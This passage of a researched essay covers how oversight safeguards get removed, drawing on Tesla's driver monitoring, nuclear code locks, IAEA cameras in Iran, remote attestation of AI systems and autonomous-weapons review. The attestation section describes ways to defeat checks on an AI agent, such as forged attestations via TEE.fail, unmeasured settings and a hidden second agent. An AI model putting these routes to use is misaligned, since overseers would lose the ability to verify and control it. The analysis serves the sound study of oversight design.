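Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver has to supervise constantly. For years Tesla checked for this mainly with a sensor in the steering system that measures twisting force, or torque. A hand resting on the wheel usually applies a little. If the sensor registers none for a while, the car displays a warning, then sounds an alarm and eventually disengages Autopilot. A weight hung on the wheel can supply the same force, as the flag handle did on the Tangara. Newer Teslas also have a camera above the windscreen mirror that estimates where the driver is looking.

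The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them for the reasons in the last three rows of this table, so 956 is not the number of crashes Autopilot caused, though people sometimes quote it that way.

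| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None listed |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | None listed |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | None listed |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
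| Cause unclear | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |

The 13 fatal frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

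According to NHTSA, these drivers had nonetheless met Tesla's criteria for engagement, so the monitoring could work as designed while the driver looked elsewhere. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among makers of comparable systems because it combined weak monitoring with few limits on where drivers could use Autopilot. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

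The accidental switch-offs show another problem with using the wheel to check for a driver. A light pull shows that a hand is there, but a stronger one cancels the automatic steering while the car keeps controlling its speed. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

The evidence shows that a driver could pass Tesla's check without watching the road. It does not give a crash rate, because NHTSA studied crashes, and its figures leave out inattentive drivers who happened not to crash and drivers who intervened in time.

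### The recall and later updates

In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot, more than 2 million cars according to Quartz. A software update made warnings more prominent, simplified how drivers switch automated steering on and off, added checks for use away from motorways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising. Tesla conceded in its filing, quoted in NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume*, that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

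In that document, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Cars with the update had crashed, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. A safeguard of this kind can be removed as easily as the approval setting in the invoice example.

Tesla has since relaxed some of the monitoring. In mid-2024 it released a version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable assistance system, that relied mainly on the cabin camera. Drivers no longer had to keep tugging the wheel as long as the camera could clearly see them watching the road. This was arguably a better check, because it measured the driver's gaze instead of the force of a hand on the wheel. A change in 2025 is harder to defend as an improvement. That December, Elon Musk, Tesla's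 chief executive, wrote that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most US states ban texting while driving, so in those states the law required more attention than the software did.

NHTSA had opened another investigation of Full Self-Driving that October, after reports that cars had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes. The investigation focused more on the system's driving than on its monitoring of drivers, but drivers have to supervise the system because of errors like these.

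The attention check is built in for the driver, who needs a trick to get around it, but Tesla could always remove it, because a car can stay in its lane without measuring torque or gaze. Over-the-air updates make removal much easier. C in the earlier inequality is close to zero, even for millions of cars, whereas altering the Tangara's pedal meant working on every cab. The updates also helped safety here, since they let Tesla deliver the recall remedy without asking owners to visit a workshop. If Tesla removed the check, drivers would soon notice that the warnings had stopped, but pedestrians and people in other cars, who also rely on the driver's attention, would get no such signal.

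### The case for loosening

Tesla argues that monitoring should match the risk, and that a car that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision. Musk also argued in 2025 that strict monitoring led some people to switch the system off, check their phones while steering by hand, and then switch it back on. If so, constant warnings may cause the behaviour they are meant to prevent. The German research on machine guards gives some reason to take this seriously, since it found that workers bypassed safeguards that got in the way of the job.

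People become worse supervisors as a system improves. Dunn and colleagues point out that automation turns an active operator into a passive monitor, and that people are bad at sustaining attention over long periods. As an invented example, suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and drivers miss 2 percent of these errors, leaving one uncorrected error every 50,000 miles. If the system improves tenfold, to one error every 10,000 miles, but drivers now miss 20 percent, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. A better system therefore does not by itself justify weaker monitoring of drivers. Monitoring would serve no purpose if the car became good enough to need no supervisor, which may happen at some point.

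Tesla's public crash statistics don't show whether its cars have reached that point. They usually give the miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device deployed, but NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police in 2021. Tesla also doesn't receive data on some crashes, for instance when the impact damages the car's antenna. A comparison of all known crashes, including minor ones, on similar roads before and after a change in monitoring would be more convincing. Tesla could make this comparison by releasing each change to some cars first, and let NHTSA check the results before releasing it to the rest.

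## Code locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a US nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. The troops who guard or carry the weapon don't normally have the code. A higher authority holds it and releases it when authorising use. A PAL therefore makes the weapon depend on a decision by someone who may be thousands of miles away, whereas a train's pedal checks for a driver in the cab. Similarly, the bank pays an invoice only with the clerk's digital signature.

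Weapons designers recognised that a skilled person might get around a lock added to a finished weapon. In later designs they put the lock deep inside the weapon and tied it to the arming process, so that tampering or entering too many wrong codes is meant to disable the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began work on this approach in 1961 and had shown by 1964 that it was feasible. The cost of removing the safeguard (C in the earlier inequality) is therefore zero for anyone with the code and close to the cost of rebuilding a nuclear weapon for anyone else. Because the details are secret, outsiders largely have to rely on the designers' claims about how well the lock resists an expert.

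The lock restrains people below the level at which the government keeps the codes, but not the president, who has the authority to order the codes released.

### Kennedy's order of 1962

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers many of the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, dates the permissive action link (PAL) to 1960 in *A History of Exceptional Service in the National Interest*. By then the United States had sent nuclear weapons to several NATO allies in Europe, on the understanding that Americans would keep control of them. Inspectors who visited the bases found aircraft on the runway loaded with working American bombs, with allied pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He told the visitors that he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons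 scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

The sentry's oversight was very easy to remove, since the aircraft could take off without him. President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped deliveries to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

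On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands, in American as well as allied hands. The declassified text, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), includes advice from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. He listed four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

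- to stop a single "psychotic" individual;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
- to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards partly achieved the first aim. The last would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one. He admitted that the available hardware was imperfect, but thought the government could equip every weapon in the European theatre with it by August 1964 for about $23 million, which he considered a small sum. He also recommended building an electronic lock into all future weapons, so that the option of using the lock would always exist.

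Commanders at any level could hold the lock codes. If circumstances demanded it, Wiesner wrote, the government could give them to the American custodian with the field unit and "thereby revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". He offered this to reassure anyone worried about readiness, but it also meant that a single decision could turn a required code back into a local formality, even with every lock in place and working.

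The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme priority over most other government work, but installation took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many short-range nuclear weapons still had no PALs. Installing the remaining locks took two more years. As late as 1981, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe had mechanical locks rather than newer electronic ones.

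### Always and never

The military had a serious reason to resist the locks. Political scientist Peter Feaver, who worked with Peter Stein on a history of them, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), calls it the "always/never dilemma". Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017) that political leaders demanded that nuclear weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and that nobody ever use them by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one demand often hurt the other. The leaders also wanted much tighter civilian control than they had over ordinary weapons, which made the dilemma worse.

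A code lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it can also cause an authorised launch to fail if the order arrives without the code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They gave readiness priority and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough.

Senior generals also had political objections, according to Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of the locks. He writes that they considered Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. According to Bellovin's *When your security is too secure* (2025), the order actually grew out of worries about host countries and about enemy troops overrunning the bases. The programme's managers changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, hoping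 that it would sound less restrictive. The military eventually accepted the locks because they improved readiness. With locks fitted, commanders could scatter weapons in a crisis, which made them harder to destroy, without giving up control over their use.

Better communications can also ease the trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that a code sent by one route has a 10 percent chance of not arriving. If the government sends it by three routes that fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But if a single attack on the capital could cut all three at once, the chance of failure could be close to 10 percent again. Feaver and Geers think that a network able to survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build it at all.

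In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces in advance to use nuclear weapons under specified conditions when there was no time to get a decision from the president. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch at various times between his administration and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s. The government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of this authority in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remains.

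If commanders are authorized to order a launch after Washington is destroyed, the codes cannot be held only in Washington. These commanders need everything required to issue a valid order, so they can also issue an unauthorized one that looks valid to everyone further down the chain. Preventing this then depends on the commanders' integrity. A president who gives them the codes therefore loses much of the protection the locks were meant to provide, even though the locks remain on the weapons.

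### The Minuteman zeros

The best-known allegation about the locks concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. Its code control was similar to a PAL and had the same purpose, but it worked on the launch system rather than inside the warhead. In an August 1963 memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, the U.S. Department of Defense put off a decision until officials had considered a feasibility study.

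Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, maintained that for years the code was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) opens with a question to Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about what he had believed the locks' status was. Blair thought the civilians in charge did not know that the code was all zeros. He also thought the Air Force worried more about obstacles to a prompt launch than about an unauthorised launch.

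The House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether anyone had ever used the code 00000000 to enable a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military flatly denied it.

Blair (2015) answered with extracts from the Air Force's own documents. According to a manual in force in 1973, the code switches would normally be set to 00000000. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the normal setting on the replacement panel was not the launch code. The launch checklist is stronger evidence because, according to Blair, it included a step for turning a switch that unlocked the missiles but no step for entering a code. A step for entering a code first appeared in the manual of March 1978, after the Air Force had installed the new panels.

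Blair also quoted a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles. The history describes a 1977 programme to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing its enabling code. From then on, the crew would receive the code only in the message ordering a launch.

The Air Force may have had a narrow sense of "code" in mind when it denied the claim. But if the command's history is right, the code was inside the launch centre until 1977. That matters much more than the exact digits, because a secret number the crew already had would have been no more of an obstacle to them than a row of zeros. The documents support Blair on this point, although he selected the extracts. Since a panel with eight switches looks like a lock whatever the setting, Congress and the president could have gone on believing that a missile needed a code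 from above.

The change in 1977 resulted from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts for those who remained, so it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. Until then the main safeguard had been a rule that two qualified people must watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. Crews had often slept anyway, Blair writes, and the Air Force had ignored it. When it officially allowed sleeping, it had to compensate for weakening the two-person rule with a code that neither crew member knew.

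### Britain's submarines

Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, one of which is always on patrol. Only the prime minister can authorise their use, but the missiles have no code locks (PALs). John Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later held a senior nuclear post in the defence ministry, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that this follows from the policy of "last resort".

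Britain is small enough for one massive attack to kill the prime minister and any deputies and destroy the means of sending an order. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions for that case. A commander who believes that such an attack has happened must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. The possibility that the letter contains an order to retaliate is meant to deter an attacker. Each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch, because a lock that needed a code from London would defeat this purpose when there might be nobody left to send the code.

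Britain's defence ministry gave another reason for not using such locks in 2007, after the BBC reported that submarine commanders could in theory fire without a code from the prime minister. The ministry argued that a launch takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, so American-style locks "are not relevant" (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). Two authorised people handle a normal launch order at every stage after it leaves the prime minister. On board, two officers other than the commander check and decode it separately.

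The crew's involvement is required by design, at least partly, because one person cannot launch a missile from a submarine, but the prime minister's involvement depends on procedure. If enough of the crew agreed to fire without an order, or believed a false one, the lack of a code would not stop them. Britain accepts that risk so that it could still retaliate if its government were killed, which puts "always" ahead of "never" in the extreme case. In ordinary times, it reduces the risk by keeping its missiles untargeted and at several days' notice to fire. An organisation within the ministry but outside the chain of command analyses every patrol, but the public can't check how well the procedures work.

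The contrast with the United States was also less sharp at sea. The US Navy long relied on crew procedures too, partly because radio contact with submarines is difficult and thieves are unlikely to reach the missiles on board. It later added a coded control.

### Promises that a human will decide

Code locks date from a time when the main worry was that an unauthorized person might use a nuclear weapon. Governments have since begun to promise that humans, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over that decision. The statement was not a treaty, and the two governments set up no inspections. Either can abandon it without the other's consent, and a change in secret software might leave no outward sign.

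In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made a milder commitment, declaring it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Only Congress can change the text, but a statement of policy with the word "should" is a weak basis for stopping a programme the Pentagon wants.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would ban the use of autonomous systems and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and it includes wider rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting,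 which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill in June 2026.

The bill was still before Congress in the autumn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the leaders of both armed services committees on 6 October. In an undated review, the watchdog group POGO described the bill as "almost done". Until it becomes law, House and Senate negotiators can drop the ban without repealing anything.

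| Safeguard | What it would take to reverse | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | A decision by either government | Perhaps nobody, unless that government announced it |
| Policy statement in the fiscal 2025 act | A new law to change the text; much less to disregard it | Congress, if the text changed; perhaps only insiders, if officials disregarded it |
| Senate draft's ban, if enacted | A new law, or a secret violation | Congress, if it voted; perhaps only insiders, if officials broke the law |
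| PAL with the code held by higher authority | Releasing the code, or rebuilding the weapon | People who handle the codes or the weapons |

Even if a government fully observed a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions, software could still influence them. An AI system could detect an apparent attack, judge how reliable the warning was and recommend a response, and a president with minutes to decide might approve it with little independent checking. This would comply with the ban because a human made the decision. A permissive action link (PAL) would not guarantee human involvement either, since it accepts a correct code from a person or a program. To make the human's part harder to remove, a government would have to keep the codes away from any automated system as well as from the troops.

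Congress might also struggle to find out about a violation. Feaver and Geers note that presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons. Many of the documents on Eisenhower's delegation and later ones stayed secret until at least 1998, about four decades after he first gave his commanders permission to fire.

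## Seals and cameras at nuclear sites, and attestation of AI systems

The code lock on an American nuclear weapon exists to stop unauthorised people from arming it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies instead on seals. Anyone with wire cutters could remove a seal, but inspectors who find it broken know that somebody may have been inside.

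Attestation does something similar for software by having a machine's hardware produce cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. Seals and attestation mainly raise p in the earlier inequality, which is the chance that someone notices the removal of oversight, and don't make that removal much harder.

### Continuity of knowledge

According to an early IAEA Bulletin, the agency's oldest surveillance device is a metal seal made of two halves that lock together and attach with a wire. The agency records the unique markings inside each seal before using it. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* explains that tampering changes these markings, so staff who examine a returned seal can tell whether it is the intact original. Inspectors can check a newer fibre-optic seal on site by comparing photographs. The housings of the agency's cameras also reveal tampering.

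Seals and cameras give the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material has been. Suppose inspectors count 100 containers of uranium, seal the storeroom and return three months later. If the seal is intact, they can rely on the old count. Otherwise, they have to establish the inventory again, which is slow and expensive.

A recount can check items that are still in the room, but it is a poor check on production. If a workshop makes centrifuge parts for a year with no camera recording, inspectors can later count the parts on the shelves but not any that somebody took away.

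Seals also depend on people to check them. According to the IAEA, its inspectors, about 275 of whom travelled regularly, verified some 27,900 seals in 2021. The agency's safeguards glossary defines the probability of detection as the chance that inspectors select the right item combined with the chance that they recognise the problem when they examine it. Random checks are more likely to miss a breach that involves few seals. If inspectors check 20 of 100 seals at random and never overlook a broken one, they have a 20 percent chance of finding a single broken seal, but about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one if five are broken.

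### Iran removes the cameras

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages a year later. In February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, but let the International Atomic Energy Agency's extra monitoring equipment keep running under a temporary arrangement. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months, and the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The agency expected to see them only if Iran returned to the deal.

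This arrangement soon failed at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. An incident there in June 2021 damaged some of the agency's equipment and destroyed data. A confidential agency report later revealed the damage, and days afterwards Iran acknowledged that it had taken down several cameras, as Karimi and Debre reported in *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*. Iran allowed replacements that December, but the agency could not be sure whether the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

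On 8 June 2022 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that all the extra monitoring equipment would be removed, and asked it to send inspectors to do so. That same week, 30 members of the agency's board voted to criticise Iran, with only Russia and China against, according to The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*. The dispute was about traces of uranium at three sites that Iran had not declared.

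Between 9 and 11 June the agency's own staff took down 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant. They stored everything on site under seal. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that about 40 other cameras stayed because the ordinary safeguards agreement covered them. The removal was open, and the agency knew exactly which devices it was losing, where they were and when they stopped recording.

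Once its monitoring equipment was removed, the IAEA could not know what happened in the places the equipment had covered. In the June 2022 issue of the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Director General Rafael Grossi told member states that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment returned within three to four weeks. By the September issue, more than 12 weeks had passed, and Grossi expected "considerable challenges" even if Iran handed over every record and the stored recordings proved complete.

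In May 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that it could not restore the knowledge it had lost about the production and stocks of centrifuges, centrifuge rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The loss did not yet extend to enriched uranium, because inspectors still regularly visited the enrichment plants and measured what they produced.

The removal brought more criticism, but Iran allowed only part of the monitoring to resume. In May 2023 the agency reported that it had reinstalled cameras at workshops in Isfahan that made centrifuge parts. Iran probably did not restore the rest partly because the other side had already used much of its leverage. The United States had left the deal, so the threat of ending it was weaker. Iran could also argue that it was withdrawing a voluntary measure, since the cameras went beyond its ordinary safeguards obligations.

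### The loss of access since 2025

The next loss was larger and had a different cause. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections and withdrew its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

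An agreement in September 2025 set out how inspections would resume, but Iran declared it terminated in November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant in the early stages of construction, but none of the damaged ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped once more. By early June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

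This time the agency lost track of the enriched uranium itself. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium (roughly enough for a bomb) within one month. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify the stockpile for 17 months.

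Satellite images were a poor substitute for inspections. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. But the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) acknowledges that, without access, the agency cannot confirm the purpose of activity at the damaged sites. The agency also did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan enrichment plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

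Iran says the attacks and the threat of more make normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats. On 10 June 2026 the board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to adopt a resolution in which it regretted Iran's continued non-compliance and said it was ready to address the timing and content of a report to the UN Security Council. That November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still asking for access, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

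### How remote attestation works

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether the company with the invoice-paying agent still runs the version that waits for a clerk's approval. The company could send a screenshot of the setting, but it could also change the setting a minute later. Remote attestation gives the insurer better evidence, in five steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer places a secret signing key inside the processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
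2. When the machine starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip combines the hashes in a protected register.
3. The insurer's software, called the verifier, sends the machine a random number.
4. The chip signs the register's contents together with that number. An old answer will not work because it contains a different number.
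5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with that of the approved version.

The protected register follows a simple rule:

new value = H(old value, H(next program))

Here H is the hash function. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a modified program cannot erase the record of its own loading. To include an AI model in this record, the start-up software also hashes the file of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

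The insurer still has to know which measurement to approve. If the developer publishes the source code and a build process that gives the same result every time, auditors can read the code, build the program themselves and calculate the expected hash.

As another check, the developer enters the hash of every release in a public log. Nobody can secretly rewrite the log, because each new state depends cryptographically on all the earlier entries. If verifiers accept only logged releases, the developer cannot give one customer a special version without approvals unless that version is also listed publicly. Someone still has to examine each release, because being in the log does not mean it is safe.

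### Systems in use and prototypes

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses this method on a large scale to run AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers that can attest that they are running software listed in Apple's public log, and Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Meta and Google announced systems with similar aims in 2025. All three companies built these systems mainly to assure users that their data stays private, but the same technique could show that a server is running a particular approval rule.

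*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to safety testing. An auditor may not want to reveal its test questions, and a developer may not want to hand over its model. The prototype loads both into a protected area of a processor, which runs the tests and signs the result along with measurements of the model and the test code. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. The researchers demonstrated this with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A model with a signed passing score may still behave badly in situations the test did not include.

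Attackers can also defeat the attestation hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a home-made device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and could then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally exclude such attacks from the threats their protections cover. This exclusion is reasonable for guarding against remote hackers, but it is a serious gap if a company might secretly remove oversight from machines in its own building.

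### What attestation can show

Even with sound hardware, attestation supports only narrow claims. For the payment agent, they would be as follows:

| Claim | What attestation can show |
|---|---|
| The machine loaded the approved release | Yes |
| It used the model that auditors tested | Yes, if the measurement includes the weights |
| The approval rule was on | Only if the measurement covers the rule and its settings |
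| Every payment went through this machine | No |
| Someone used the clerk's key to approve a payment | Only if the measured program checks the signature and reports the result |
| The clerk read the invoice | No |

Changes are easy to hide in the settings. If the agent reads its approval threshold from a database after starting, a manager could raise the threshold from $0 to $1 million without altering the measurement. The developer can prevent this by measuring the settings too, or by making the program reject settings that lack an auditor's signature.

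A company could also leave the attested agent running for the insurer and make most of its payments with a second agent elsewhere. The IAEA has the same difficulty, since a camera in a declared workshop cannot record work in an undeclared one. Attestation also shows which software is running but not what it is used for, so it would not by itself prove OpenAI's claim that it can verify how the military uses its models.

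Records of the clerk's behaviour can give some further evidence. If the clerk approves a ten-page invoice two seconds after it appears, they almost certainly did not read it. But a five-minute delay does not show that they did, because they may have been doing something else.

### Who has to be watching

In the earlier example, removing the clerk saved $200 a day, with a 10 percent chance of discovery and a $100,000 penalty. If attestation made discovery certain, the expected penalty would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, or 500 days of savings. But if discovery were still certain and the penalty were only $1,000, the company would recover it in five days. Iran's removal of the cameras resembles the second case because discovery was certain and Iran evidently judged the consequences acceptable.

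Making removal visible therefore deters it only if someone who sees it can impose a penalty that matters to whoever did it. An insurer can cancel a policy, a regulator can impose a fine and a customer can leave. A member of the public who notices a change in a release log may only be able to publicise it. The IAEA's board can refer a country to the Security Council, but Russia and China, which voted against the 2022 resolution, can veto action there.

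Publicity can still work when the other side has something to offer or withhold. Iran let the agency replace the cameras at Karaj after months of pressure and negotiation. The new cameras restored surveillance, but the agency still lacked knowledge of what had happened in the months without it, so the speed of the response also matters.

The fastest response is automatic. Apple's phones refuse to send any data to a suspicious server, rather than reporting it and waiting for someone to act. The bank in the invoice example could similarly reject payments from any machine that failed attestation. Removing the approval rule would then stop the payments, so attestation would become part of a design that requires approval, as well as a way to detect the rule's removal. A faulty chip or a late entry in the log would also block legitimate payments, and the bank would have to accept that disruption.

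Too many false alarms would undermine this arrangement. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 machines that attest every hour, and 1 percent fail for harmless reasons such as a recent update. Staff would face 100 failures an hour and would probably start approving exceptions without investigating them, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "P" to continue after an error message. Whoever maintains the list of approved versions has even more power, because they could add a version that lacks the approval rule, and machines running it would pass every check.

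## Legal and policy review of autonomous weapons

Seals and attestation can reveal a change to a system already in use. A weapons review happens earlier, when officials check a weapon against law or policy before a military develops or fields it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its review is a natural time to ask what the human does and whether anyone could later remove the human's role. International law and US policy both require reviews, but neither requires reviewers to ask whether that role could be removed.

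### Article 36 of Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and more than 170 states have joined it. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This includes general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, and any specific treaties the state has joined. Each state reviews its own weapons. It doesn't have to publish the result, and no international body checks it.

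The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes compliance with the laws of war, advises states in its 2006 guide to begin legal review while a weapon is still a concept and to repeat it as the design develops. Published counts, including those of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, have generally found evidence of a standing review process in about 20 states or fewer. The true number may be higher, since states can keep their reviews secret.

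Article 36 does not mention a human operator, so an operator matters to the review only if the weapon's legality depends on one. Suppose a drone finds vehicles and waits for an operator to confirm each target before it fires. If its software can't reliably distinguish an army truck from a farmer's, lawyers might approve the drone only with an operator. They can make the operator a condition of approval, but that condition is written in a legal opinion, and the drone may still be able to fire without confirmation. According to the ICRC's commentary on the treaty, states should assess the normal use they expect at the time of the review, not every possible misuse. A reviewer could therefore approve the drone without considering what happens if somebody removes the confirmation step.

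Removing a drone's human confirmation step later should trigger a new review, because the ICRC's guide covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. It is harder to say which smaller software updates also require one. If the drone came with a second mode that skips confirmation, switching to it would not modify the weapon, so the original review would have to cover both modes. The ICRC and SIPRI have both raised the problem of weapons that keep learning in use, because such a weapon may have changed since lawyers approved it.

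The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own rules. For autonomous weapons, those rules include a second, more senior review.

### What "designed to allow" means

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by what the operator does:

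- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself after activation.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also does this, but its design lets an operator step in and stop an attack.

The directive requires all of these weapons to be "designed to allow" commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This rule governs what the weapon makes possible and does not require a person to decide on each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that such judgment does not require manual control of the weapon and can mean broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces will use it. A commander who considers which civilians might be in an area before sending an autonomous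 weapon there for an hour may have exercised enough judgment to satisfy the directive.

The US government has deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. This makes the rule hard to break. The invoice-paying agent with an approval setting would meet a similar rule, because its software allows a clerk to judge each payment. It would arguably still meet the rule after a manager turned the setting off, as long as the clerk could turn it back on.

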